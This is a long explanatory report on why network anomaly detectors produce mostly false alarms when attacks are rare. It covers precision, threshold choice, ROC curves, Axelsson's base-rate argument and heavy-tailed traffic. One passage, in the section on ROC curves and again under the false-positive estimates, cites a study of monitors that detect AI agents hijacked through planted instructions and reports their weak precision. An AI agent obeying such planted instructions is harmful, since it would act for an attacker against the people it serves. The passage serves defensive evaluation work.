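# The base-rate problem and false positives in network anomaly detection

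## How a network anomaly detector works and how its errors are counted

Network anomaly detection is a method of finding intrusions in a computer network by building a statistical picture of its usual traffic and raising an alarm when new traffic departs from it. It is a form of intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for signs that someone is breaking in or abusing access they already have. The best-known weakness of anomaly detection is false alarms. Attacks are a tiny share of network traffic, so even a detector that misjudges very little harmless traffic can raise many more false alarms than correct ones.

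The basic design started with the logs of single computers. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) proposed using mainframe billing records to work out a normal range of behaviour for each user, and sending a security officer a list of exceptions. One worked example compares five users' hourly logons on two days about twenty days apart. Each user's score is the sum of the squared differences, and the five scores are 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. A cutoff between 11 and 41 would put the third and fifth users on the officer's list. In 1987 Dorothy Denning turned the approach into a general model, which assumed that misuse of a system looks different from ordinary use. Two years later Todd Heberlein, a student at the University of California, Davis, applied it to network traffic, and a Pearson textbook chapter dates the start of network intrusion detection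 to his program.

### From packets to an alarm

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry a piece of content and the addresses of the sender and receiver. Inspecting the content of every packet is slow, raises privacy problems, and achieves little when the content is encrypted. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) describes how monitoring has moved towards summaries called flows for these reasons.

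*Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for exporting summaries of network traffic, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. (A port is a number that the receiving machine uses to determine which program the data is for.) When a laptop loads a web page, a metering process at the router typically writes two flow records, one for each direction. Each contains the addresses and ports, the start and end times, and the number of packets and bytes, but not the text of the page.

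*Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Representations for Network Intrusion Detection* (Guerra et al., 2025) describes GraphIDS, the detector used as an example in the remaining steps. Its input is a flow record with 43 or 53 features, depending on the dataset. Each feature is a number that describes the flow, such as its byte count. The software rescales every feature so that its values in harmless training traffic range from 0 to 1. Otherwise, byte counts in the millions would outweigh the other features.

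The choice of features matters because a detector cannot react to anything its features leave out. Guerra and colleagues found that the timestamps in the newer datasets added noise, so they removed them. *Collaborative Zone-Adaptive Zero-Day Intrusion Detection for IoBT* (2026), which presents a detector for networked military equipment, drops addresses, ports and timestamps and keeps 32 features.

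Next comes the score. GraphIDS first draws the network as a graph, with machines as points and flows as arrows between them. A neural network then turns each flow into a list of numbers, $h_i$, that reflects both the flow itself and the flows immediately around it. A second network, an autoencoder, squeezes this list into a more compact form and tries to rebuild it, working on windows of up to 512 flows at a time. The score is the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

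$$s_i = \lVert h_i - \hat{h}_i \rVert^2$$

The autoencoder is trained only on harmless flows, so it gets good at rebuilding common patterns and tends to do badly on patterns that were not in its training data. The size of the error can therefore serve as a measure of how unusual a flow is, but the formula has no term for whether the flow is an attack.

A score is not yet an alarm. Someone has to choose a threshold, and designers do this in quite different ways:

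- GraphIDS takes the cutoff that works best on a validation sample in which the attacks are already labelled. Its model trains without any examples of attacks, then, but its alarm line does depend on them. Guerra and colleagues leave calibration without labelled attacks to future research.
- *FALCON-C* (2026), on a detector for connected vehicles, starts with a plain number: any flow with an error above 0.6 is malicious. A few training samples turned out to score around 1.6, so a harmless flow resembling them would have set off an alarm, and the designers redrew the boundary to allow for this.
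- The detector for military equipment starts from the 95th percentile of the errors, which flags 18,735 of 374,695 samples. A percentile rule fixes the number of alerts in advance. It would flag one sample in twenty from traffic that contained no attack at all, and partly for this reason the designers replace it with a cutoff that adapts to the data.
- The 1980 study suggests reporting any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. It puts such values in the outer five percent, but for a bell curve the right figure is about one percent. Either way, a cutoff of this kind amounts to deciding beforehand how much ordinary behaviour to flag.

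In the last step, a human analyst investigates the alert. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US standards agency NIST, note that an alert usually carries only basic information, so the analyst has to go back to the system for the rest. They add that it is often hard to work out why an anomaly detector raised an alert. GraphIDS, for example, essentially outputs a flow and a large reconstruction error, and the analyst must find out whether the cause was an intruder, new software or a backup.

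### Signatures and anomalies

The main alternative is signature detection, which compares traffic with descriptions of known bad activity. Scarfone and Mell give the example of an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment named freepics.exe, both marks of a known piece of malware. An analyst who gets an alarm from this signature knows at once what it is about. But if the attacker renames the file freepics2.exe, the signature no longer matches. MITRE's *Network Traffic Signature Analysis* points out that encryption can also defeat a signature by hiding the bytes it would match.

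An anomaly detector compares network activity with a profile of what is normal. In another of Scarfone and Mell's examples, a network's profile shows that web activity takes up 13% of bandwidth at the internet border during working hours, and the system alerts an administrator when the share rises well above that. This method can detect malware that nobody has seen before if it does something unusual, such as opening large numbers of connections.

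Anomaly detection is used despite its drawbacks because it can detect attacks that nobody has described yet. Its profile of normal traffic requires no knowledge of attacks, whereas a signature can be written only after somebody has discovered and described an attack, though a broad signature may also catch close variants. There is some evidence of this limitation in signature-based systems. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reports that their detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to them in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency.

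Anomaly detection finds unusual activity, and Axelsson is careful to write only that it "promises" to find novel attacks. A new attack that looks like everyday traffic gets a low score and passes, while plenty of unusual traffic is harmless. The 1980 study had already noted that statistical tests are unlikely to detect insider misuse such as an authorised user printing Snoopy calendars or extracting two records too many. Most products combine several methods, according to Scarfone and Mell, so the practical choice is usually how much weight to give each.

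### Four outcomes and three rates

For any event that a detector judges there are four possible outcomes. The event is an attack or it is harmless, and the detector raises an alarm or it does not. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 flows, of which 100 belong to attacks. (The numbers are invented, and they are generous: real attacks are usually much rarer.)

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
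| Attack | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Three rates follow from the table. The detection rate, also called recall, sensitivity or true positive rate, is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 90 out of 189, or about 48%. The denominator is a row total for the first two rates and a column total for precision, which is why more than half of the alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is 1%.

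Analysts experience precision directly, as the share of their alerts that are real attacks, and unlike the other two measures it depends on how common attacks are. Axelsson calls it the Bayesian detection rate, after the theorem that links the three. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) reports a detection rate of 73.5%, a false positive rate of 1.1% and a precision of 96% for an autoencoder tested on data from cyber-physical systems (computers that control physical equipment). This detector catches a smaller share of attacks than the one in the table and flags a slightly larger share of harmless events, yet its precision is twice as high. The difference comes from the test data, in which about 27% of the observations must have been attacks for the three figures to be consistent.

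Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is close to useless here, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%, slightly more than the 98.9% scored by the detector in the table. *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), a study of the messages that control electrical substations, warns of the same problem in its own data, where about 93% of traffic is normal and a carelessly chosen threshold can give high accuracy but catch few attacks.

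The phrase "false alarm rate" has caused confusion because many authors use it for the false positive rate, while others use it for the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. In the table above, the false positive rate is 1% and the share of alarms that are false is 52%. Weather forecasters use the second meaning. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on warning accuracy, puts that share at 0.76 for US tornado warnings in 2003, meaning that about one warning in four came true. In computer security, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) counts four formulas published under this name, including one that measures missed attacks.

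Careful authors also confuse these measures. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate as the share of harmless events flagged, but a page later uses the term for the share of alarms that are false, writing of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms. *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate industrial intrusion detectors, gives the correct formula for precision, but the accompanying sentence describes the detection rate. This report avoids the term "false alarm rate". It uses "false positive rate" for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm and "precision" for the share of alarms that are correct.

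### Moving the threshold

None of these rates is a fixed property of a detector, since all of them change with the threshold. Here is the same invented detector at three settings, again with 100 attacks among 10,000 flows:

| Threshold | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False positives | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97 | 3 | 495 | 97% | 5% | 16% |
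| Middle | 90 | 10 | 99 | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| High | 60 | 40 | 10 | 60% | 0.1% | 86% |

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses more attacks, and lowering it does the reverse. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Every ROC curve starts at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. As Axelsson explains, a detector that flagged events at random would lie on the straight line between these points, so a useful detector has to lie above it. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve. Improving the curve requires a better score, which usually means better features or a better model.

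There is no neutral way to pick the best threshold, and the common formulas disagree. The substation study uses the Youden index, which is the detection rate minus the false positive rate. Of the three settings above, the low threshold scores highest on this index (0.92, against 0.89 and 0.60), even though five in six of its alarms are false. GraphIDS uses the macro F1-score, which combines precision and detection rate, once for attacks and once for harmless traffic, and averages the two results. The high threshold scores best on this measure, even though the detector then misses 40 attacks in 100. Unlike the Youden index, the F1-score takes account of how rare attacks are, but neither reflects how much harm a missed attack does or how many analysts are on duty. Scarfone and Mell observe that many organisations accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks, which takes up more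 of their analysts' time.

### What counts as one event

Each of these rates is a proportion of the units of analysis, the things a detector judges and counts. A unit might be a packet, a flow, everything one machine does in a day, or an entire attack campaign. The 1980 study treated the choice of unit as the first question to settle. It chose the job or session for monitoring users, but noted that this unit may make little sense for monitoring files.

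Error rates can change enormously with the unit being counted. If an attacker guesses passwords over 5,000 flows and the detector flags 50 of them, the detection rate is 1% by flow but 100% by attack, because an analyst who follows up any one of the 50 alarms will find the attacker. The false positive rate also depends on the unit. On a network with 2,000 machines and 10 million flows a day, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 10,000 false alarms a day if the unit is a flow, but only two if the unit is one machine's activity over a day. Two papers that both report 0.1% may therefore imply very different workloads for analysts.

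The unit also affects what a detector can find. El Mahdaouy and colleagues point out that most learning-based detectors assess each flow independently, although the evidence of a real attack campaign is often spread across many flows and several machines, over minutes to days. Each flow may look ordinary even when the sequence is unusual. GraphIDS partly addresses this by including neighbouring flows in its calculation, but it still classifies one flow at a time.

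Axelsson lists the unit of analysis among the field's open problems and admits he partly sidestepped it. His model installation produces a million log entries a day. He estimates that an average intrusion touches ten entries, so he treats every ten as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day. The DARPA evaluation assumed 66,000 a day, so he had to rescale its results to compare them with his own requirement. The size of an event can also change how rare attacks appear. It doesn't in Axelsson's model, because two intrusions a day account for 20 of the million entries or 2 of the 100,000 events, which is the same share. If each intrusion touched only one entry, attacks would account for 2 in a million entries but 2 in 100,000 events, a share ten times as high.

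## Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Three numbers determine a detector's precision exactly: how common attacks are, what share of them the detector catches, and how often it flags harmless events. The formula can be derived by simple counting.

Suppose a detector examines $N$ events. Let $\pi$ be the base rate (the share of those events that really are attacks), $T$ the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate. There are then $\pi N$ attacks, of which the detector flags $\pi T N$, and $(1-\pi)N$ harmless events, of which it flags $(1-\pi)FN$. Precision, $p$, is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, and $N$ cancels out:

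$$p = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}$$

For the hypothetical detector that examined 10,000 flows containing 100 attacks, $\pi$ is 0.01, $T$ is 0.9 and $F$ is 0.01. The formula gives a precision of 48%, the same as counting its alarms. On a network where attacks are a hundred times rarer, the same detector's precision would drop to 0.9%, even with $T$ and $F$ unchanged.

People who estimate such figures by intuition tend to ignore the base rate, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. In a population of a million, the test flags 99 of the 100 people who are ill and 9,999 who are not. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, a result that Axelsson admits surprised him too.

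The relation is often easier to use in the form of odds, meaning the number of correct alarms for each false one:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{T}{F}$$

Here $\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the prior odds of an attack, or the number of attacks per harmless event. The likelihood ratio, $T/F$, is how many times more likely an attack is to trigger an alarm than a harmless event is. An alarm multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. On a network with 50,000 harmless events for every attack, a detector needs a likelihood ratio of 50,000 before an alarm is as likely to be right as wrong.

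Solving for $F$ gives the largest false positive rate that still allows a chosen precision:

$$F = \frac{T\pi(1-p)}{p(1-\pi)}$$

For a precision of 50% this is very nearly $T\pi$, so at least half the alarms will be correct only if the false positive rate is no larger than the base rate times the detection rate. Going from 50% to 90% precision means cutting $F$ by another factor of nine. With a detection rate of 70%, the limits are:

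| Base rate | Largest $F$ for 50% precision | Largest $F$ for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 71,000 | 1 in 640,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 13 million |

### Axelsson's installation

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to an imaginary computer installation, and he expanded the argument in the journal version a year later. The installation has a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. One security officer, who probably has other duties, looks after it. As already mentioned, it produces a million log entries (audit records) a day and sees two attempted intrusions, each touching about ten records, an estimate from an earlier study of Unix logs. The base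 rate is then

$$\pi = \frac{2 \times 10}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00002$$

or one in 50,000. In events of ten records, that is two intrusions among 100,000 events a day, for which the formula gives these values of precision:

| $F$ | False alarms a day | Precision at $T=1$ | Precision at $T=0.7$ | Precision at $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 17% | 12% | 2% |
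| 0.00001 | 1 | 67% | 58% | 17% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 67% |

A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000 produces two correct alarms a day and one false one. Axelsson gives its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as 66%. At a more realistic detection rate of 70%, precision is 58%. If the false positive rate rises to one in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, and precision is about 2%. At that rate, Axelsson writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He requires that no more than about half the alarms be false. Nobody had tested operators' tolerance for false alarms in computer security, but he reads studies of control rooms in power stations and paper mills as a sign that most operators would have lost faith in the device by the time half its alarms were false.

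The table also shows why the false positive rate $F$ matters so much more than the detection rate $T$. Doubling $T$ improves the odds that an alarm is real exactly as much as halving $F$, but $T$ cannot exceed 1. A detector that catches 70% of intrusions can improve its odds by a factor of at most 1.43 by catching more, while $F$ can fall by a factor of ten or even a hundred. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) describes a company choosing between two products, one of which detects a tenth more attacks but raises a hundred times as many false alarms. The odds that an alarm from that product is real are about 90 times worse.

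Optimizing for precision alone can produce a poor detector, though. Cárdenas and colleagues note that precision is highest when the false positive rate goes to zero, even if the detection rate goes to zero with it. In the table, a detector that misses nine intrusions in ten can match the precision of one that misses none if its false positive rate is one-tenth as high. The officer also learns little from the absence of an alarm, since 99.998% of events at this installation are harmless anyway.

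### How the detectors of the 1990s compared

In 1999 Axelsson doubted that even detectors that use written rules could get down to one false alarm per 100,000 events while still catching at least half the intrusions. For the journal version, he checked this against published results, requiring a detection rate of 0.7 at a false positive rate of 0.00001. He found three usable sources.

The only study he counted as anomaly detection was a 1993 one by Helman and Liepins, which reported on two programs. Both had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Warrender and colleagues had tested several methods on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. Most of these calls were recorded on working machines. Two of the methods, a rule learner called Ripper and a statistical model of sequences, came close to the requirement. So did the best signature detector in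 the DARPA evaluation, though two other entries were at least ten times worse. Several systems missed the requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000. In his installation, between one in ten and one in a thousand of their alarms would be correct.

Axelsson concluded that anomaly detection "may have a long way to go" and that the picture for signature detection was less clear. His conclusion about anomaly detection rests on only one study of two programs, and it also depends on how he classified the methods. Warrender's group, whose results were among the best he found, looked for departures from normal sequences of system calls, which is anomaly detection by most definitions.

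He acknowledged other weaknesses. He took the most favourable value when a study reported a range, and he had to estimate some points because the studies gave no numbers. He could not get the DARPA data because of US export restrictions, and the organisers withheld the names of the systems they had tested. He also suspected that DARPA's false positive rates were too low. The organisers had changed the attacks between training and testing, but he thought they had not changed the background traffic, so a detector with too narrow a model of harmless traffic would not have raised the extra false alarms that new traffic would cause. He concluded that proving detectors cannot meet the requirement would take as much work as showing that they can.

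### What a ROC curve hides

Neither axis of a ROC curve depends on the base rate. The detection rate is measured only on attacks and the false positive rate only on harmless events, so the curve is the same whether attacks make up half of all events or one in a million. The usual summary is the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that look for AI agents taken over by an attacker's planted instructions. One had a respectable area of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every correct one.

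Scale is also a problem. On a plot ten centimetres wide, a false positive rate of 0.001 lies a tenth of a millimetre from the left edge, and a rate of 0.00001 a thousandth of a millimetre. No reader could tell these two rates apart, though in Axelsson's installation they separate a useless detector from a fairly good one. In his first paper, he drew the requirement at full scale, as a line that runs straight up the left edge. For the journal version, he cut the horizontal axis off at 0.05 in one graph and at 0.0001 in another. A logarithmic axis also works.

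A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate, which is also called recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) uses a toy example of 20 cases to show how this differs from a ROC plot. The classifier in the example has a detection rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4. Its precision is 0.6 with ten positive and ten negative cases but 0.33 with five positives and fifteen negatives, while its accuracy and its position on a ROC plot stay the same. Random guessing always gives the same diagonal on a ROC plot, but on a precision-recall plot it gives a horizontal line at the base rate, which drops as attacks become rarer. Cárdenas and colleagues had already proposed the same pair of axes for intrusion detectors.

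This works only if the test data contain attacks in a realistic proportion, and often they do not. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for traffic floods meant to overwhelm industrial networks. In one of its three test sets, attacks make up 97.4% of the samples. The detector's counts on that set imply a precision of 99.97%, so a precision-recall curve drawn from these data would look nearly perfect, as does the ROC curve, whose area is 0.9992. Using the formula, Alemayehu and colleagues calculate that the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 9% if one flow in a thousand belonged to an attack. Anyone who knows $T$ and $F$ can do this calculation for any base rate, and the result is more informative for a buyer than either curve.

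Researchers also disagree about whether the area under the ROC curve or the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better when one class is rare, 167 of them without a citation. They prove that it is not better in general. Correcting the order of two neighbouring cases improves the ROC area by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but the precision-recall area increases more when the pair is near the top. They recommend the ROC area where misses are especially serious, since the threshold will then probably be low, and the precision-recall area where false positives are much worse than misses.

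When intrusions are rare, the precision-recall area is probably a better guide than the ROC area. The advice above seems to favour the ROC area because a missed intrusion usually costs far more than a false alarm, but the best threshold can still be high. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) calculate the setting with the lowest expected cost for a detector modelled on one of the DARPA entries, assuming that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. At DARPA's base rate, that setting has a false positive rate of just 0.00015. Harmless events are so numerous that the threshold must be high to limit the total cost of false alarms, so only the top of the ranking matters. Ulvila and Gaffney would use neither area and would compare expected costs directly.

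### How much depends on the inputs

The formula follows from counting and holds for any detector, network or definition of an event. But the share of alarms that are false depends on the numbers put into it, and there are reasonable objections to Axelsson's numbers.

Axelsson assumed his base rate. He calls his probabilities subjective and asks for measurements, some of which working security teams have since supplied. The DARPA evaluation had 43 attacks in 660,000 network sessions, a base rate of 0.000065. This is about three times Axelsson's figure, but the organisers put the attacks in themselves, so it is hardly independent evidence. Even at this higher rate, most of a weak detector's alarms would be false. With a detection rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.001, precision would rise from 1.4% to 4.4%.

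Axelsson overstates how common intrusions must be to affect his calculations, suggesting a figure of about 30% of events. With the same weak detector, half the alarms would be true once 0.14% of events were intrusions, or about 140 intrusions a day at his installation. That would be a lot for a small office, but a flood attack can exceed it within seconds. The flood detector built by Alemayehu and colleagues reaches 84% precision when 5% of flows belong to an attack, compared with 9% on the same data when one flow in a thousand does. Axelsson's argument therefore applies much more strongly to detectors that look for quiet intrusions than to those that look for floods.

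#### Changing the unit

The base rate also depends on what counts as one event. Suppose Axelsson's installation has 50 machines and the two daily intrusions hit different ones. If the detector judges each machine once a day, the base rate is 2 in 50, or 4%, which is 2,000 times higher than before. For 50% precision at a detection rate of 0.7, the false positive rate then has to stay below about 3% instead of 0.0014%.

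The target is hardly any easier, because the number of false alarms the officer can tolerate has not changed. Catching 70% of two intrusions a day gives 1.4 correct alarms on average. Half the alarms will be correct if there are also 1.4 false ones, whether the detector is judging 100,000 events or 50 machines. But the detector must now judge more activity correctly at once, since each machine-day contains 2,000 events.

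The simplest way to judge a machine is to flag it if any of its events raises an alarm. If each harmless event has a 0.00001 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, a harmless machine has a 2% chance of being flagged on a given day. That makes about one false alarm a day, as before, and precision stays at about two thirds for a detector that catches every attack. If the chance is 0.001 per event, 86% of the harmless machines would be flagged every day and precision would still be under 5%. Precision improves substantially only if the detector examines a machine's events together and finds evidence that no single event contains, or if the false alarms happen to fall on the same few machines. Judging a whole day's activity also delays the verdict until the day is over, and the officer then has 20,000 audit records to look through.

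Counting alarms by a small unit, such as the packet, can make the problem look worse than it is. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* takes a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, treats every packet as an event and assumes that the detector wrongly flags 0.37% of them. That produces about 443,000 false alarms an hour. If an analyst can check twelve an hour, the network needs nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. But one harmless download can consist of thousands of packets, and an analyst who recognises the download can dismiss all of its alarms together. The paper acknowledges that sessions are a less troublesome unit and suggests removing repeated alerts.

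#### Clustered events

Attacks and false alarms both come in bursts. The formula still holds, because it needs only averages and does not assume that events are independent, but bursts change what the average means to an analyst. If the 100 daily false alarms in Axelsson's worst case all come from three misconfigured machines, the analyst has three machines to investigate and two real intrusions to find. Precision is then 40% counted by machine, although it is still 2% counted by event. A burst of alarms can also strengthen the evidence of an attack, as long as the alarms do not all share the same innocent cause.

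#### Cheap checks

Alarms can be worth responding to even when most are false. In the example from Ulvila and Gaffney, where a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the cheapest policy at DARPA's base rate is to respond to every alarm. The detector then catches 72% of attacks, and by the formula 24% of its alarms are correct. Responding remains worthwhile until the base rate falls below about one in 15 million, at which point only 0.2% of alarms would be correct. By that standard, it is worth responding to the detector in Axelsson's installation, where 2% of alarms are correct.

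This is a good answer to anyone who treats 50% as a fixed rule. But it assumes that the hundredth false alarm of the day costs no more than the first, and that the person checking it is still paying attention. At twelve checks an hour, 102 alarms take eight and a half hours, which is a full day's work for an analyst and more time than a part-time security officer has. Organizations can also choose a policy between responding to every alarm and ignoring them all. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* works out how long to wait after a signal before acting on it. In simulations, a simplified version of this policy did better than common alternatives, including rules that act after a fixed number of strikes.

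#### The false positive rate is an estimate too

The formula also takes $F$ as known, but a measured false positive rate is only an average over the harmless activity in the test. In another of the test sets used by Alemayehu and colleagues, the false alerts came mainly from a few of 17 recordings. The measured rate was 0.61%, but allowing for differences between recordings gave a 95% interval from 0.16% to 1.78%. If one flow in a thousand belongs to an attack, precision over this range runs from 38% down to 5%.

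The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless activity. The detector of hijacked agents with an area under the curve of 0.879 wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the harmless sessions that its benchmark classes as hard. Abbasi and colleagues found that, with 2% of sessions attacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard.

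## Why normal traffic is hard to define

An anomaly detector that wrongly flags only one in 100,000 harmless events needs a model of normal traffic that covers the other 99,999, including those from a monthly backup or a printer that broke this morning. It has to learn this model from past traffic, which is an unreliable guide because of bursts, faults, new software and earlier attacks. Even a perfect model of past traffic would only show whether an event is usual, while the security officer wants to know whether it is harmless.

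### How detectors learn what is normal

*Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) divides the learning methods into four groups. Statistical methods summarise ordinary traffic in a few numbers, in the simplest case the mean and standard deviation of each feature. A more elaborate statistical method, principal component analysis, finds the few combinations of features that account for most of the variation in the data and flags whatever does not fit them. Clustering groups similar flows and flags any flow far from every group, so the result depends heavily on how the designer measures distance. One-class classifiers, which include autoencoders such as the one in GraphIDS, draw a boundary around harmless examples. Forecasting methods predict the next value in a series, such as the traffic volume in the next minute, and flag the actual value if it is far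 from the prediction.

Nearly all of these detectors end by comparing a score with a threshold. *IDSForge* (2026) points out that this defines normal traffic only implicitly, through an opaque function, so nobody can read the definition and check it for gaps.

The methods share the assumption behind Denning's 1987 model, that exploiting a system's weaknesses "involves abnormal use" of the system. Denning was writing about activity on a single computer. Gates and Taylor (2006), in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, argue that researchers applied the assumption to networks almost unchanged and did little to test whether it held there. They also distinguish it from its converse, that abnormal activity is malicious. A detector misses attacks that are not abnormal and raises false alarms on abnormal activity that is not malicious.

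These are two of nine assumptions that Gates and Taylor found in the research. The others are that attacks are rare, that attack-free training data exist, that simulated data are realistic, that traffic does not change, that false positive rates above 1% are acceptable, that "malicious" means the same thing everywhere, and that administrators can interpret the anomalies.

Denning's original assumption is partly true. Rimmer and colleagues cite a study by Iglesias and others that measured how far attacks lie from the rest of the traffic. On average, attacks were farther from it than harmless flows were, but the two distributions overlapped so much that no threshold on distance alone could separate them. The overlap depends on the features, and a designer who knows which attack to expect can choose features that reduce it.

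### Bursts, long tails and cycles

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when a flow's size is more than four standard deviations above the mean. If flow sizes followed a normal distribution, about 3 harmless flows in 100,000 would trigger an alarm.

Sizes on real networks tend to be heavy-tailed, meaning that most flows are tiny and a few are enormous. A common model for such data is the Pareto distribution, in which the share of values above $x$ is

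$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}$$

if the smallest possible value is 1. The exponent $\alpha$ determines how quickly large values become rare. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the mean is $\alpha/(\alpha-1) = 1.67$ and the standard deviation is 1.49. The alarm line is therefore at $1.67 + 4 \times 1.49 = 7.63$, and the share of flows above it is $7.63^{-2.5}$, or about 6 in 1,000. That is some 200 times as many as under the bell curve.

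In an installation with 100,000 harmless events a day, like Axelsson's, the rule would produce 3 false alarms a day if sizes followed the bell curve and about 620 if they followed the Pareto distribution. To get back to 3 a day, the designer would have to move the line to about 41 standard deviations, which is 38 times the mean flow size. An attacker could then steal data in flows 30 times the average size without setting off an alarm.

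An exponent of 2.5 is also fairly mild. At 2 or below, the variance is infinite and the sample standard deviation tends to keep growing as more data come in, so a threshold of four standard deviations has no fixed value. A designer can avoid assuming a distribution by setting the threshold at a percentile of past traffic. But estimating the level that one harmless flow in 100,000 exceeds takes far more than 100,000 harmless flows, all recorded under comparable conditions.

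Comparable conditions are hard to find. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), probably the best-known critique of machine learning for network intrusion detection, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson note that even basic quantities such as bandwidth, connection length and the mix of applications can vary immensely within a single network over seconds to hours. Large bursts occur regularly in healthy traffic.

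Traffic also follows daily and weekly cycles. A single threshold for the whole week would be too tight on Monday morning and too loose on Sunday night. A detector can instead keep a separate profile for each of the week's 168 hours, but ten weeks of traffic include each hour only ten times. Some attacks are visible only against such a profile. Rimmer and colleagues give the example of an infected machine contacting the server that controls it, a connection that can look ordinary except for its timing.

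### Harmless oddities and everyday attacks

Unusual traffic is often harmless. Much of the evidence for this is old, and Gates and Taylor collected a good deal of it. A 1990 study of a computer science department's network traced its anomalies to four causes, none of them malicious: a flood of broadcast messages, a faulty machine that transmitted continuously, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. Two years later Steven Bellovin found odd packets that came from faults in routers and servers. In 2003 Mahoney and Chan reported that many of the anomalies their detector found were due to "legal but unusual protocol implementations". In 2005 Lakhina and colleagues sorted anomalies into eight classes, only four of which were potentially hostile. The other four were very large transfers, sudden crowds of visitors to a website, outages, and one machine sending content to many others.

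Software has changed a great deal since then, but Rimmer and colleagues took a similar view in 2022. They say it is commonly acknowledged that an anomaly flagged by a network detector is most probably a false alert.

Attacks can also be ordinary. Any machine connected to the internet soon receives scans, which are attempts to find out which addresses respond and what programs run there. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 remote machines each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Their scans made up about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of successful incoming connections. A detector trained on that day's traffic would probably treat scanning as normal.

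Gates and Taylor conclude from such figures that attacks are not rare, but this holds only if a scan counts as an attack, and they say that some organisations consider scanning a nuisance at best. If scans did count, the base-rate problem would largely disappear, because a detector that flagged every scan would have excellent precision. But that detector would be useless at most sites, where nobody acts on a scan. Rimmer and colleagues accept that large-scale hostile traffic is common but add that the sophisticated intrusions defenders most want to find are still rare. The base rate that matters for precision is the share of events somebody would act on, and that share stays low despite constant scanning.

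### Training data from a live network

Most anomaly detectors need harmless traffic to learn from. According to Rimmer and colleagues, researchers now agree that traffic from a live network is never free of attacks unless someone cleans it, usually with some manual work. If an attack stays in the training data, the detector learns it as normal and may then miss similar attacks.

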